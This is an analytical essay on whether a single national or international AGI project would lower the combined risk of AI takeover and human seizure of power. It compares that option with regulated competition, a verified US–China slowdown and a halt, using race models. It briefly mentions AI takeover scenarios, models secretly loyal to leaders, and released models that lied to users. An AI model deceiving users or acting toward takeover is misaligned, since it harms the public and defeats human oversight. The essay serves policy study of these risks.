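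A national project would still face pressure from China. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious than they should have been. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that a separate office assess Chinese progress, since a team that wanted to go faster would have a reason to exaggerate it. Another group would develop technology for verifying a treaty, so that both countries could slow down together. These precautions are sensible, but a president convinced that China was about to win would probably put heavy pressure on a board that kept voting to wait.

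### Why a coalition, and not one government

The people who favour an international project worry about a national one for a simple reason. If it succeeded, one government would control superintelligence.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this could turn into control of everything else. Someone has to decide whose instructions an AGI ultimately follows, and by default the project's governing board would decide. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the board's AI systems might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The board could still choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

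A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government has far more force and can step in, as Forethought expects it would. The result would be a government project set up in haste and without allies. On this view, the realistic alternative to an international project is a rushed national one, not several companies competing indefinitely. A coalition planned in advance could easily carry less risk of dictatorship than a rushed national project. The argument depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one place, and Forethought says only that nobody can rule this out.

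Forethought acknowledges that a coalition including the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain than a single government. Other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to stop a single government from dominating the world, but these threats would work less well against such a coalition. A coalition therefore makes it less likely that one leader rules everyone, but it may make it more likely that its members together rule everyone else. Forethought thinks this would be much less bad than dictatorship. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, whereas then including the whole world multiplies it by less than 100. This argument might not reassure people in countries outside the coalition, which could include Nigeria or Brazil.

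### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill turned these ideas into a concrete plan, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He warns that many of the details are surely wrong, but thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. In the formula, the monopoly is meant to raise f and the limits to lower a.

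The plan is named after the satellite organisation Intelsat, and Forethought describes it as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon or a science project. Members would buy shares and earn a return. Five of the nine proposed founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry, which gives them some leverage over the United States. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, to make China more likely to join later.

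The plan would ban members from training a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Members would also have to let inspectors check that such a model wasn't learning to automate AI research. The ban would end the race among members, which is the main way the plan would raise f. Non-members that kept to the limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. If China preferred to race anyway, f would depend on how far ahead the project was.

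**Larger training runs.** The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for a longer lead that would let the project stop and start at the most dangerous moments. He also thinks a month of delay is worth more once AI systems can do research, because the project could then put very large numbers of them to work on safety. The plan would backfire if the members failed to slow down later.

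The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that kept to the rules, and later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their shares. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, including whom the AI obeys, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. One purpose of this rule is to stop anyone from making the AI loyal to a single country or person.

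If every share carried a vote, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points to reach two thirds, roughly what the other founders have in total. But if companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. Only the need for six of the nine founders to agree would then stop it from deciding alone, and the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits that requirement. The omission looks like an oversight and would be easy to fix.

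**Split weights.** The project would encrypt its models so that unlocking them required the agreement of two thirds of the founders (again, six out of nine). In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the same note, MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method. The project would choose a random curve (a polynomial of degree five) that hides the key at a known position, and give each founder one point on it. Any six founders could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five would learn nothing about it.

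Under MacAskill's proposal, half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. The switches are meant mainly to deter the United States from seizing the data centres once the project has built AGI.

### Could the United States accept these limits, or break them?

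MacAskill thinks even a government confident of building AGI alone could gain a good deal from joining an international project. Allies would share the cost and guarantee the supply of chips. Talented researchers who would refuse to work for a purely American government project might agree to join an international one. If these benefits didn't persuade the government, the allies could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, to sell to China instead, or to start a rival project, much as several European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

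These threats would be hard to carry out, since Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. MacAskill replies that the threats might barely need to be credible, because the allies would be asking for so little and the United States would still control most of what happened. But such a small demand may also do very little to lower the risk that the United States dominates the project. American leaders would probably concede more if they expected an intelligence explosion, but MacAskill thinks it more likely that they won't.

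The United States might find it easier to break the agreement later than to refuse to sign it. Secret sharing protects stored copies of a model, but the project has to decrypt a model to run it, and half the chips would be on American soil. American forces could enter a data centre while the model was running, and the allies would then have to use the kill switches before the Americans disconnected them. MacAskill concedes that the United States might never agree to switches that other countries controlled, and Forethought mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. Under that version, if the United States broke the treaty, it would lose access to about half of the computing power, which would slow it down but not stop it.

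The kill switches could also create a danger. If any founder could use them alone, an adversary would need to hack, bribe or threaten only one of the nine governments to disable the project.

All these safeguards would be weakest after the intelligence explosion, when the United States might no longer need Dutch machines, Japanese materials or anything else from other countries. MacAskill treats the arrangement as temporary, to be replaced within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. But if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the most important decisions would probably fall within those five years, so the temporary rules would have to work well enough to govern them.

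### A looser alliance

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would require less of the US government. The US government would make decisions after informing or consulting its allies, who could complain or leave but not vote. Belfield thinks formal voting would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted.

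The partnership would grow in stages. It would order the next generation of AI chips, build one large computing centre in the United States and train one frontier model there. If that went well, it would build a bigger centre every year or two. The precedent is CERN, whose members paid for one particle accelerator at a time. Older proposals for a "CERN for AI" often stopped at a shared research centre, and in 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering a €100 billion plan of that kind. Belfield goes further and proposes a monopoly, but one that doesn't rely on a ban. Chipmakers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively for a time, while companies outside it would get the previous generation.

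The United States would find this much easier to accept than MacAskill's plan. But the allies' only real protection would be the threat to leave, which would lose its force once the United States no longer needed them. The allies would still provide a softer check. A president could not easily hide a large training run from several partner governments, and China might have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

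Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The national project is the most secure, but it comes last on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. In the formula's terms, Belfield expects a national project to have a positive value of *a* and an allied one to have a negative value. These are one author's judgements, and a ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between the options are.

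Either kind of project might be slow. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level that should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Protection against a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. Researchers might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, accept investigations into their finances and private lives, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Those with close family in hostile countries might lose their jobs. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research, and joint decisions with allies could add further delay.

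Supporters can accept much of this objection. In the earlier example, the leading company was nine months ahead of China but could pause for only one month because of its American rival. If bureaucracy and security delayed a merged project by four months, it would still have five months to spend on safety. The objection becomes serious if the delays use up the whole lead, or if slow officials make bad decisions about safety, which a larger lead would not fix. Belfield and MacAskill both mention bureaucracy as a drawback, but neither estimates how many months of delay it would cause.

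### MacAskill's comparison, and his doubts

MacAskill compares a coalition of democracies with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Disadvantages of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| US-only government project | Less risk of dictatorship; more legitimate; more sharing of benefits; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy, which could lose the lead or cause mistakes that end in AI takeover; harder to keep secrets |
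| Regulated private companies | A monopoly is likelier, so less racing and more time for safety; perhaps better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian governments; less deadlock | Less legitimate; less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

The case for a coalition looks strongest when the alternative is a US-only project, because a coalition spreads power among several governments and may lengthen the lead. The main argument for preferring a coalition to a UN-led project is that the United States would never agree to a UN-led one. Forethought adds that global democracy might not protect against authoritarianism. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join a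 coalition. However, an opinion poll is weak evidence of how governments would vote on a board.

Most of MacAskill's hesitation about a coalition comes from comparing it with regulated private development, the only comparison in which he lists concentrated power as a disadvantage of the coalition. He tentatively thinks a coalition is the best feasible option overall, and he does not currently plan to continue this line of research. His Forethought colleagues Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson lean against merging even the Western projects.

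In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version, he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, for two reasons. He now thinks an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is more likely to be fairly mild. That would make a pause at the critical moment less valuable but would also make it harder for anyone to seize power, so the effect on the break-even point is unclear. He also thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment, since companies want products that do what customers ask. This weakens the case for any monopoly, because there would be less takeover risk for it to remove. If takeover risk under private development were only 5%, a project that added 5 percentage points of seizure risk would have to eliminate that takeover risk entirely to break even at r = 1.

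## The case against one project: regulated competition or a verified slowdown

Opponents of a single project can also oppose the race that its supporters want to end. Some want several companies to keep competing under enforced safety rules. Others want the United States and China to slow down together while many companies stay close to the frontier. If either arrangement is achievable, it could be a better choice than a single project, even if a single project is better than a race.

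### What rivals are good for

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's 2024 Forethought paper on Western AGI projects, which they updated in March 2025, makes the fullest case for keeping several developers. They use "centralising" to mean either merging the American projects or shutting down all but the leader. They worry mainly that this would concentrate power.

Rival laboratories employ people who understand the technology well enough to spot misconduct and who have a commercial reason to expose it. After a merger, most of those people would work for the organisation they might need to accuse. That would probably make misconduct easier to hide, such as building models that are secretly loyal to a few leaders.

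Competition also gives the public access to advanced AI, because a company that holds back its best model loses customers to one that doesn't. When Davidson and Hadshar posted the paper on a forum, one reader objected that a monopolist would have good reason to sell, since it could charge far more than its costs. A co-author replied that the monopolist could sell weaker models at a large markup and use the best ones to entrench itself, and the reader largely agreed. Another reader thought people could wait a few years for the benefits. The authors worried more about the imbalance of power during those years than about the delay.

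A merger would also bring AI development closer to the government. The president and other officials have limited time, so they can't work as closely with five companies as with one. Closer ties would give the single project more access to the state's resources and make the project and the government less able to restrain each other.

Hadshar and Davidson accept that good design could help. A project could publish its risk analyses, accept a ban on lobbying and investing in the media, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. But its leaders could later reverse these policies, whereas a company in a competitive market loses customers if it stops serving them, whatever its leaders prefer. Written safeguards would therefore lower the added seizure risk, a, only while someone outside the project was strong enough to enforce them.

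### Less racing at home, perhaps more with China

The paper accepts that a merger would reduce racing among Western laboratories, but argues that the effect would probably not be large, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulators can restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition can even encourage safety, if companies scrutinise each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers with more trustworthy products.

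The evidence on customers has since become less encouraging. In a later exchange on the forum, a reader pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the reader, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. A co-author agreed that this was evidence against relying on consumer pressure, and had also become more worried about racing, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better. The co-author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. This position is narrower than a general defence of competition and would allow some mergers.

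A single American project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause. But the Chinese government might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. And if the American government had justified its merger as a way to beat China, it would find pausing politically difficult even with a longer lead. Hadshar and Davidson think the race would probably intensify, in which case the removable share of takeover risk, f, could be close to zero or negative.

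They are also unsure about security. One reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. A co-author replied that each project only has to be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. The co-author expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and perhaps the fifth. Merging the projects might do more to keep out terrorists and smaller states than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-guarded target and would have more motivation to do so.

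### "Probably net bad", and how that could be wrong

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that the answer is very unclear, and they say no one should be sure that a merger would be good.

They list several ways they could be wrong. It might be impossible to secure more than one project, or regulators might fail to restrain competing companies. China might lack the chips to speed up in response to a merger, so the American lead would grow. Someone might invent safeguards that reliably prevent a single project from seizing power. The risks of AI takeover and of dangerous technology spreading might be high enough to outweigh everything else. A merger might be inevitable. A good single project might be politically achievable, or the achievable versions of competition might be bad.

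On the last point, they add that good versions of both arrangements probably depend on a competent US government. A government that can regulate five companies well could probably run one project reasonably well, and a government that would run a project badly might also regulate badly. It is therefore misleading to compare an accountable monopoly with a lawless race, or excellent regulation with a corrupt monopoly. They think how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen, and they would rather work on improving both.

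The conclusion also depends on takeover risk being fairly low, as one forum reader noted. Another reader argued that having several projects would raise that risk. On this argument, building an AGI is like drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. Each project makes its own draws, and one bad draw may be enough for disaster, because destroying is easier than defending. If each of three projects has an independent 5% chance of producing a disastrous system, the chance of at least one disaster is 14.3%. Merging them into one project that makes a single draw would remove 65% of that risk. With a = 5 points and r = 1, the break-even takeover risk would be only 7.7%, well below 14.3%, so the merger would easily be worthwhile.

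This is a powerful argument if the draws are independent. But laboratories use similar methods, so a flaw that makes one system dangerous may well be present in the others. If they all succeed or fail together, three projects are no riskier than one, apart from the effects of racing. A co-author also replied that a single responsible company might make the others safer. It could find a way to align AI and share it, or produce experiments so alarming that everybody else became more careful. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors. The co-author expected a responsible company to matter more than an irresponsible one for the next few years, but accepted that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

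John Wentworth, another commenter, thought the paper had missed the most important consideration, which was that centralising would massively slow progress. He gave the example of nuclear fusion, where researchers tried many designs in the 1960s but, on his account, progress became very slow once governments concentrated their money on a few large machines of one type. Another reader blamed the slow progress on inadequate materials and electronics, which would make the concentration of funding a result of the difficulty rather than its cause.

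Hadshar and Davidson mentioned bureaucracy as a drawback because the delay it causes might shrink the lead over China. For someone who thinks alignment needs more time, that delay is a benefit. A co-author called this position reasonable but preferred deliberate work on safety to delay caused by incompetence. A slow project would raise f only if its staff used the extra time well and foreign rivals didn't use it to overtake the project.

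### Is a merger coming anyway?

Some supporters of a single project think that governments or markets will create one regardless, so the only useful task is to make it a good one. Hadshar and Davidson don't think a merger is certain, though they agree that if it were, it would be better to start designing it early.

Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition law also works against monopolies. A harder objection is that the first company to automate AI research might get so far ahead that no rival could catch up. The proposed remedies are outside oversight and rules requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained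 with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. These rules might work, but a government would have to impose them before the leader became too powerful to regulate.

Officials will want a large role in AI for national security, but they can get one through contracts and partnerships. So far in 2026, the US government has delayed and restricted model releases without merging any companies, which fits this prediction but is weak evidence about what it would do during an intelligence explosion. One reader of a 2026 plan for a slowdown thought the plan's obvious omission was a government takeover of the companies. The reader argued that if voters come to fear AI and dislike its makers, the presidential candidate who promises to seize the laboratories will have the simplest message.

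### One trainer, many builders

Davidson and Hadshar also describe a compromise in which one organisation would do only the first and most expensive stage of development, pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. This "Pre-Training Project" would also test its models for catastrophic dangers and do any further training that either task required. More than five private companies would then turn the models into products and sell them.

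Within the West, only the project would be allowed to train bigger models, so there would be no race to build them. But the project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices, spend its profits on lobbying or choose how people used its models. The arrangement might keep most of the benefit of a monopoly while concentrating much less power.

The proposal's weak point is that it would still let the project build AI agents that do AI research, which the project needs for its own work. Those agents could start an intelligence explosion. The project's leaders might have no products to sell but still control the most powerful technology in the world. According to the proposal, more work is needed to find out whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

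They also suggest the reverse, in which several companies train models but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. One reader thought regulation this intrusive amounted to centralisation. A co-author disagreed, because a regulator that can refuse permission doesn't have sole control of the technology. The regulator could still favour a friendly company, but it would have no superintelligence of its own.

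### Bostrom's shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks who owns AGI matters more than how many projects there are. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes that ordinary companies build it and that people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. The host government, most likely the United States, would set safety rules and promise not to confiscate the companies. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this, so much of his advice is to avoid nationalisation.

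Bostrom trusts property law because it is old and well tested, unlike any new charter for AGI. Rich and influential shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure. Foreign governments could buy a stake instead of treating the project purely as a threat, although he doubts this would persuade China to give up its own efforts. To make confiscation harder, a company could place data centres in several countries and give foreign governments cryptographic keys. If two thirds of those governments withheld their keys, the American data centres would stop.

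Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned equally by Americans alone would have a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates a slightly lower coefficient, 0.90 to 0.92, for the ownership of shares worldwide.

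This comparison is a poor guide to the danger of a seizure of power. That danger depends on whether anyone can take control alone, so voting rights matter more. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote each and others, which could go to founders, carry 1,000. A founder who held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares would outvote the other 99%, held in one-vote shares, by about ten to one. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread, but he allows for this structure because founders may insist on keeping control.

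Open investment is also compatible with a monopoly. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or many, which he says depends on whether misaligned superintelligence or ordinary market power is the bigger concern. In his one-company version, the government would help the chosen company buy its rivals, or would license nobody else. This single project with shareholders might have a lower value of *a* than one run by a security agency, because the company and the government could each block the other. But he admits that regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion and that officials might have to work inside the company. This would weaken the separation between company and government that makes his model attractive.

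### A slowdown with many companies at the frontier

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan rejects both the race and the monopoly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the aim is for multiple companies in multiple countries to approach superintelligence slowly and safely.

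The two governments would first find the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. They could trace most existing ones through sales records and large data centres' electricity use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, the planners expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips. These chips would go to data centres that both countries could inspect, and engineers could have the monitoring equipment ready in a year or two. The planners estimate that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

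All training of new models would stop while the governments negotiated. When it resumed, companies would have to publish their research, including their algorithms and training methods, but not the models' weights. Both countries would raise a common limit on capabilities at the same pace and then, in the mid-2030s, hold it at about the level of the best human experts. Companies would keep these AIs in closely guarded data centres and use them for alignment research. No one would build superintelligence until researchers were confident that they had solved alignment.

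Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the work, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. Under Plan A, companies and countries that had fallen behind could catch up, because everybody could read the leaders' research and nobody could pull away in an intelligence explosion. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the other governments could check that it did. If this worked, it would lower the risks of both AI takeover and a human seizure of power. A single project would then reduce takeover risk by less, and increase seizure risk by more, when compared with Plan A than when compared with today's race.

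Publishing research is risky, though. In a discussion of the plan, a reader argued that open research might reveal an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, where no inspector would find it. This reader wanted to restrict communication among researchers instead. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, either could use it in secret. The AI Futures Project's answer is to slow algorithmic progress and get most of the improvement in AI from more computing power.

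Davidson objects to that in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as when the pause began, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and in 2040 it could take less than a day. China would also be in a stronger position than now, because it would have access to American research and many more chips.

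To prevent this, the plan puts each country's data centres within reach of its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheat's data centres and lose its own. Davidson doubts that a government would go through with this, because it would wreck its own economy. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages both sides from attacking, but here the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a cheat. Davidson would start by banning new chips and letting software improve slowly, since governments could allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy existing ones.

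Davidson remains sympathetic to the plan and thinks it would reduce AI takeover risk far more than it would raise the chance of Chinese dominance. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is much more hostile. The plan has detailed rules for detecting and punishing violations but none for deciding what to ban. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by threatening and yelling at each other. Inspectors could also see most of what people asked AI systems to do, which in an economy run by AI means most of what people do. The planners reply that even a loosely structured agreement is better than the present race, and that abuse is less likely when the public can see how companies train their models. The surveillance objection is serious because an agreement meant to spread power could give two governments a new way to control people.

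### Stopping altogether, or limiting research

Other critics think nobody, including a single project, should be building superintelligence yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous progress until it can continue safely. Members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. The paper presents a halt as the only acceptable way to deal with the risk of AI takeover.

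The AI Futures Project treats a halt, which it calls "Plan S", as a serious alternative to Plan A. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, it says the choice depends on how long an agreement would last and whether more capable AIs would help with safety. It expects a halt to collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race, so it wants to use the time to make progress. Nate Soares, a prominent supporter of a halt, thinks researchers who rely on AIs for help with alignment will probably reach the wrong answers. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop.

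Kokotajlo also recommends much milder measures, according to Rodriguez and Cox. For example, the law could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. The government would also track chips, protect whistleblowers and build up its own expertise in AI.

A limit on research would give competing companies some of what Aschenbrenner wanted from a merger. If it slowed every American company by a similar amount, the leader could spend more time on safety with less fear that an American rival would overtake it. The delay would still use up part of the American lead over China, unless China slowed down too.

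### Better than a race, but not the best choice

The table uses invented numbers to compare one project with three alternatives. The project has a takeover risk of 18% and a seizure risk of 10%, and the two disasters are assumed to be equally bad.

| Alternative to the project | Takeover risk | Seizure risk | f | a | Break-even takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated race | 30% | 5% | 40% | 5 points | 12.5% |
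| Regulated competition | 20% | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 50% |
| Verified slowdown | 12% | 4% | −50% | 6 points | none |

The project is clearly worthwhile compared with a race, because the 30% takeover risk is well above the 12.5% threshold. It is far from worthwhile compared with regulated competition. Both disasters are more likely under the project than under the slowdown.

The usual answer is that the better alternatives won't happen. American companies would oppose a slowdown, and a confident Chinese government might see no need for one. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots and many other technologies. The planners behind Plan A concede that China would have less reason to sign an agreement if it caught up, but they reply that the United States would then have more. They put the chance that something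 like Plan A will happen at only 5–20%.

In the invented example, the combined risk is 35% with a race, 28% with the project and 16% with a slowdown. If a failed attempt at a slowdown led straight back to the race, the attempt would need a better than 37% chance of success to beat a guaranteed single project. A 20% chance would leave an average risk of 31.2%, which is higher than the project's 28%.

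But a single project isn't guaranteed either. It would require a merger that the companies might resist, or a treaty that gave allies some control over American AI, and the result might lack the safeguards its designers wanted. If an attempt to create a good project had a 40% chance of success and otherwise left the race in place, the average risk would be 32.2%, slightly higher than for the attempted slowdown. If political feasibility is a reason to doubt a slowdown, it should be considered for a single project too.

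The outcome after a failure matters even more. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a Plan A contributor, thinks the plan would still help if governments carried out only part of it. If negotiations with China fail four times out of five, but the inspections and safety rules prepared for them leave the United States with regulated competition, the average risk is 23.2%, which is lower than with a guaranteed single project. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress.

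## How much AI takeover risk would one project remove?

Part of the risk of an AI takeover comes from competition, which gives developers a reason to hurry. The rest comes from the difficulty of controlling very capable AI, which a single project would face too. The share of the risk that a single project would remove, f, is large if developers mostly know how to build AI safely but can't spare the time, and small if they would make the same mistakes without rivals.

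Nobody can measure f directly, but economists have built several models of AI races, and these show which assumptions make it large.

### What a lead is worth

The best-known early model is in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is harmless if the team took full precautions and certain to cause a disaster if it took none. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the main result is that each team can rationally cut its precautions to win, even though everyone then faces a high risk of calamity.

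Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader spends more than its lead on safety, the second team can win by taking almost no precautions. The leader therefore spends exactly its lead:

risk = 1 − lead

where a lead of 1 would pay for full precautions. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1). The average risk is then 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. A single team has no reason to skimp, so its risk is zero.

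More information makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows its own skill or its rivals', the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Leaders who can see a rival close behind cut safety to almost nothing, and this outweighs the extra care of leaders who can see that they are far ahead. Less hostility between teams would let the leader be more careful. If each team thought a rival's safe victory was half as good as its own, the leader could spend twice its lead on safety, because the second team would rather lose to a careful winner than win recklessly.

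Merging all the teams would remove 100% of the risk in this model, but only because of two generous assumptions: that complete safety is always possible with some sacrifice, and that a monopolist loses nothing by waiting. The teams also choose only once, so they cannot watch one another and respond, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*.

### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds the effect of market structure. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

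A simpler model with the same ingredients gives a sense of how much this could matter (the model and its numbers are invented). Let n firms share a pool of resources equally. Each firm puts a fraction x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of arriving first is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the AGI it builds is disastrous with probability x. If the firms spent everything on speed, AGI would arrive at a rate of 40% a year. They discount future profits at 5% a year, and a firm earns nothing if it loses or if the AGI is disastrous. The firms settle on the value of x at which none of them would gain by changing it:

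(1 − 2x)(x + 0.125) = x(1 − x)/n

A single firm chooses a 25% chance of disaster and takes ten years on average to reach AGI. Three firms choose a 42.6% chance and take just under six years. Merging them would remove 41% of the risk. The rest would remain because even a single firm loses money by waiting.

Merging the three firms into two would remove much less risk. Two firms choose 38.4%, so f is only 10%. A monopolist that waits gets its profits later, but a firm with even one rival may lose them altogether by waiting. A third firm makes this only slightly worse.

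Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. To use invented figures, suppose success is worth 10 to the winner, a disaster means a loss of 100 for everyone, and the risk of disaster is 12%. Even a firm certain to win the race would expect to lose 3.2. But a firm that drops out while others continue expects to lose 12, so it stays in. A monopolist with the same beliefs would stop until the risk was lower, which makes this the most favourable situation for a merger.

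Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always speeds up AGI, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Extra resources raise the risk when the number of firms is above the critical size, but can lower it when there are fewer firms, because there is more to spend on safety as well as speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

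Policies other than a merger can also help in their model. A firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down, and so can a public project that puts safety first while private firms carry on. They find that consolidation and cautious public entry improve welfare in some environments. If a public laboratory could make private ones more careful, a government might get part of the benefit of a monopoly without creating one.

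### Three developers, two or one

Gan, whose model of rival laboratories also helped to illustrate the formula, gives a more detailed account of what delay achieves. The dangerous period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and takes 18 months at full speed. The danger at each moment is

(danger of having the current model + danger of training a stronger one) × e^(−S)

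where S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower laboratory reaches each stage with more knowledge, but also spends longer exposed to the danger of the models it already has.

A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total danger by at least

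Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the commercial prize as a share of what the industry stands to gain. With three laboratories, the formula gives 8.3% a month. With one, it reduces to r, or 0.25% a month, so a monopolist would accept many delays that competitors would refuse.

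The table compares the three models. The risks depend heavily on each model's assumptions, so the shares are more informative.

| Model | Risk with three developers | With two | With one | f, three to two | f, three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the precipice*, skills known | 75% | 67% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Simplified speed and safety model | 43% | 38% | 25% | 10% | 41% |
| Gan's main case | 75% | 53% | 6% | 29% | 92% |

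In all three cases, cutting the number of developers from three to two removes far less risk than cutting it to one. A global project would leave one developer, but a national project might leave two if a foreign rival stayed close behind.

Gan's 92% is almost certainly too high for any real project. To get the risk down to 6%, a monopolist would have to put only 0.06% of its computing power into capability research and spend 69 months on a transition that could take 18. A government is very unlikely to wait that long. If the extra delay can't exceed 12 months, the risk is 47% and f falls to 37%. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to make three laboratories race at a given speed. This assumes that competition explains the hurry, so the model can't be used to test whether it does.

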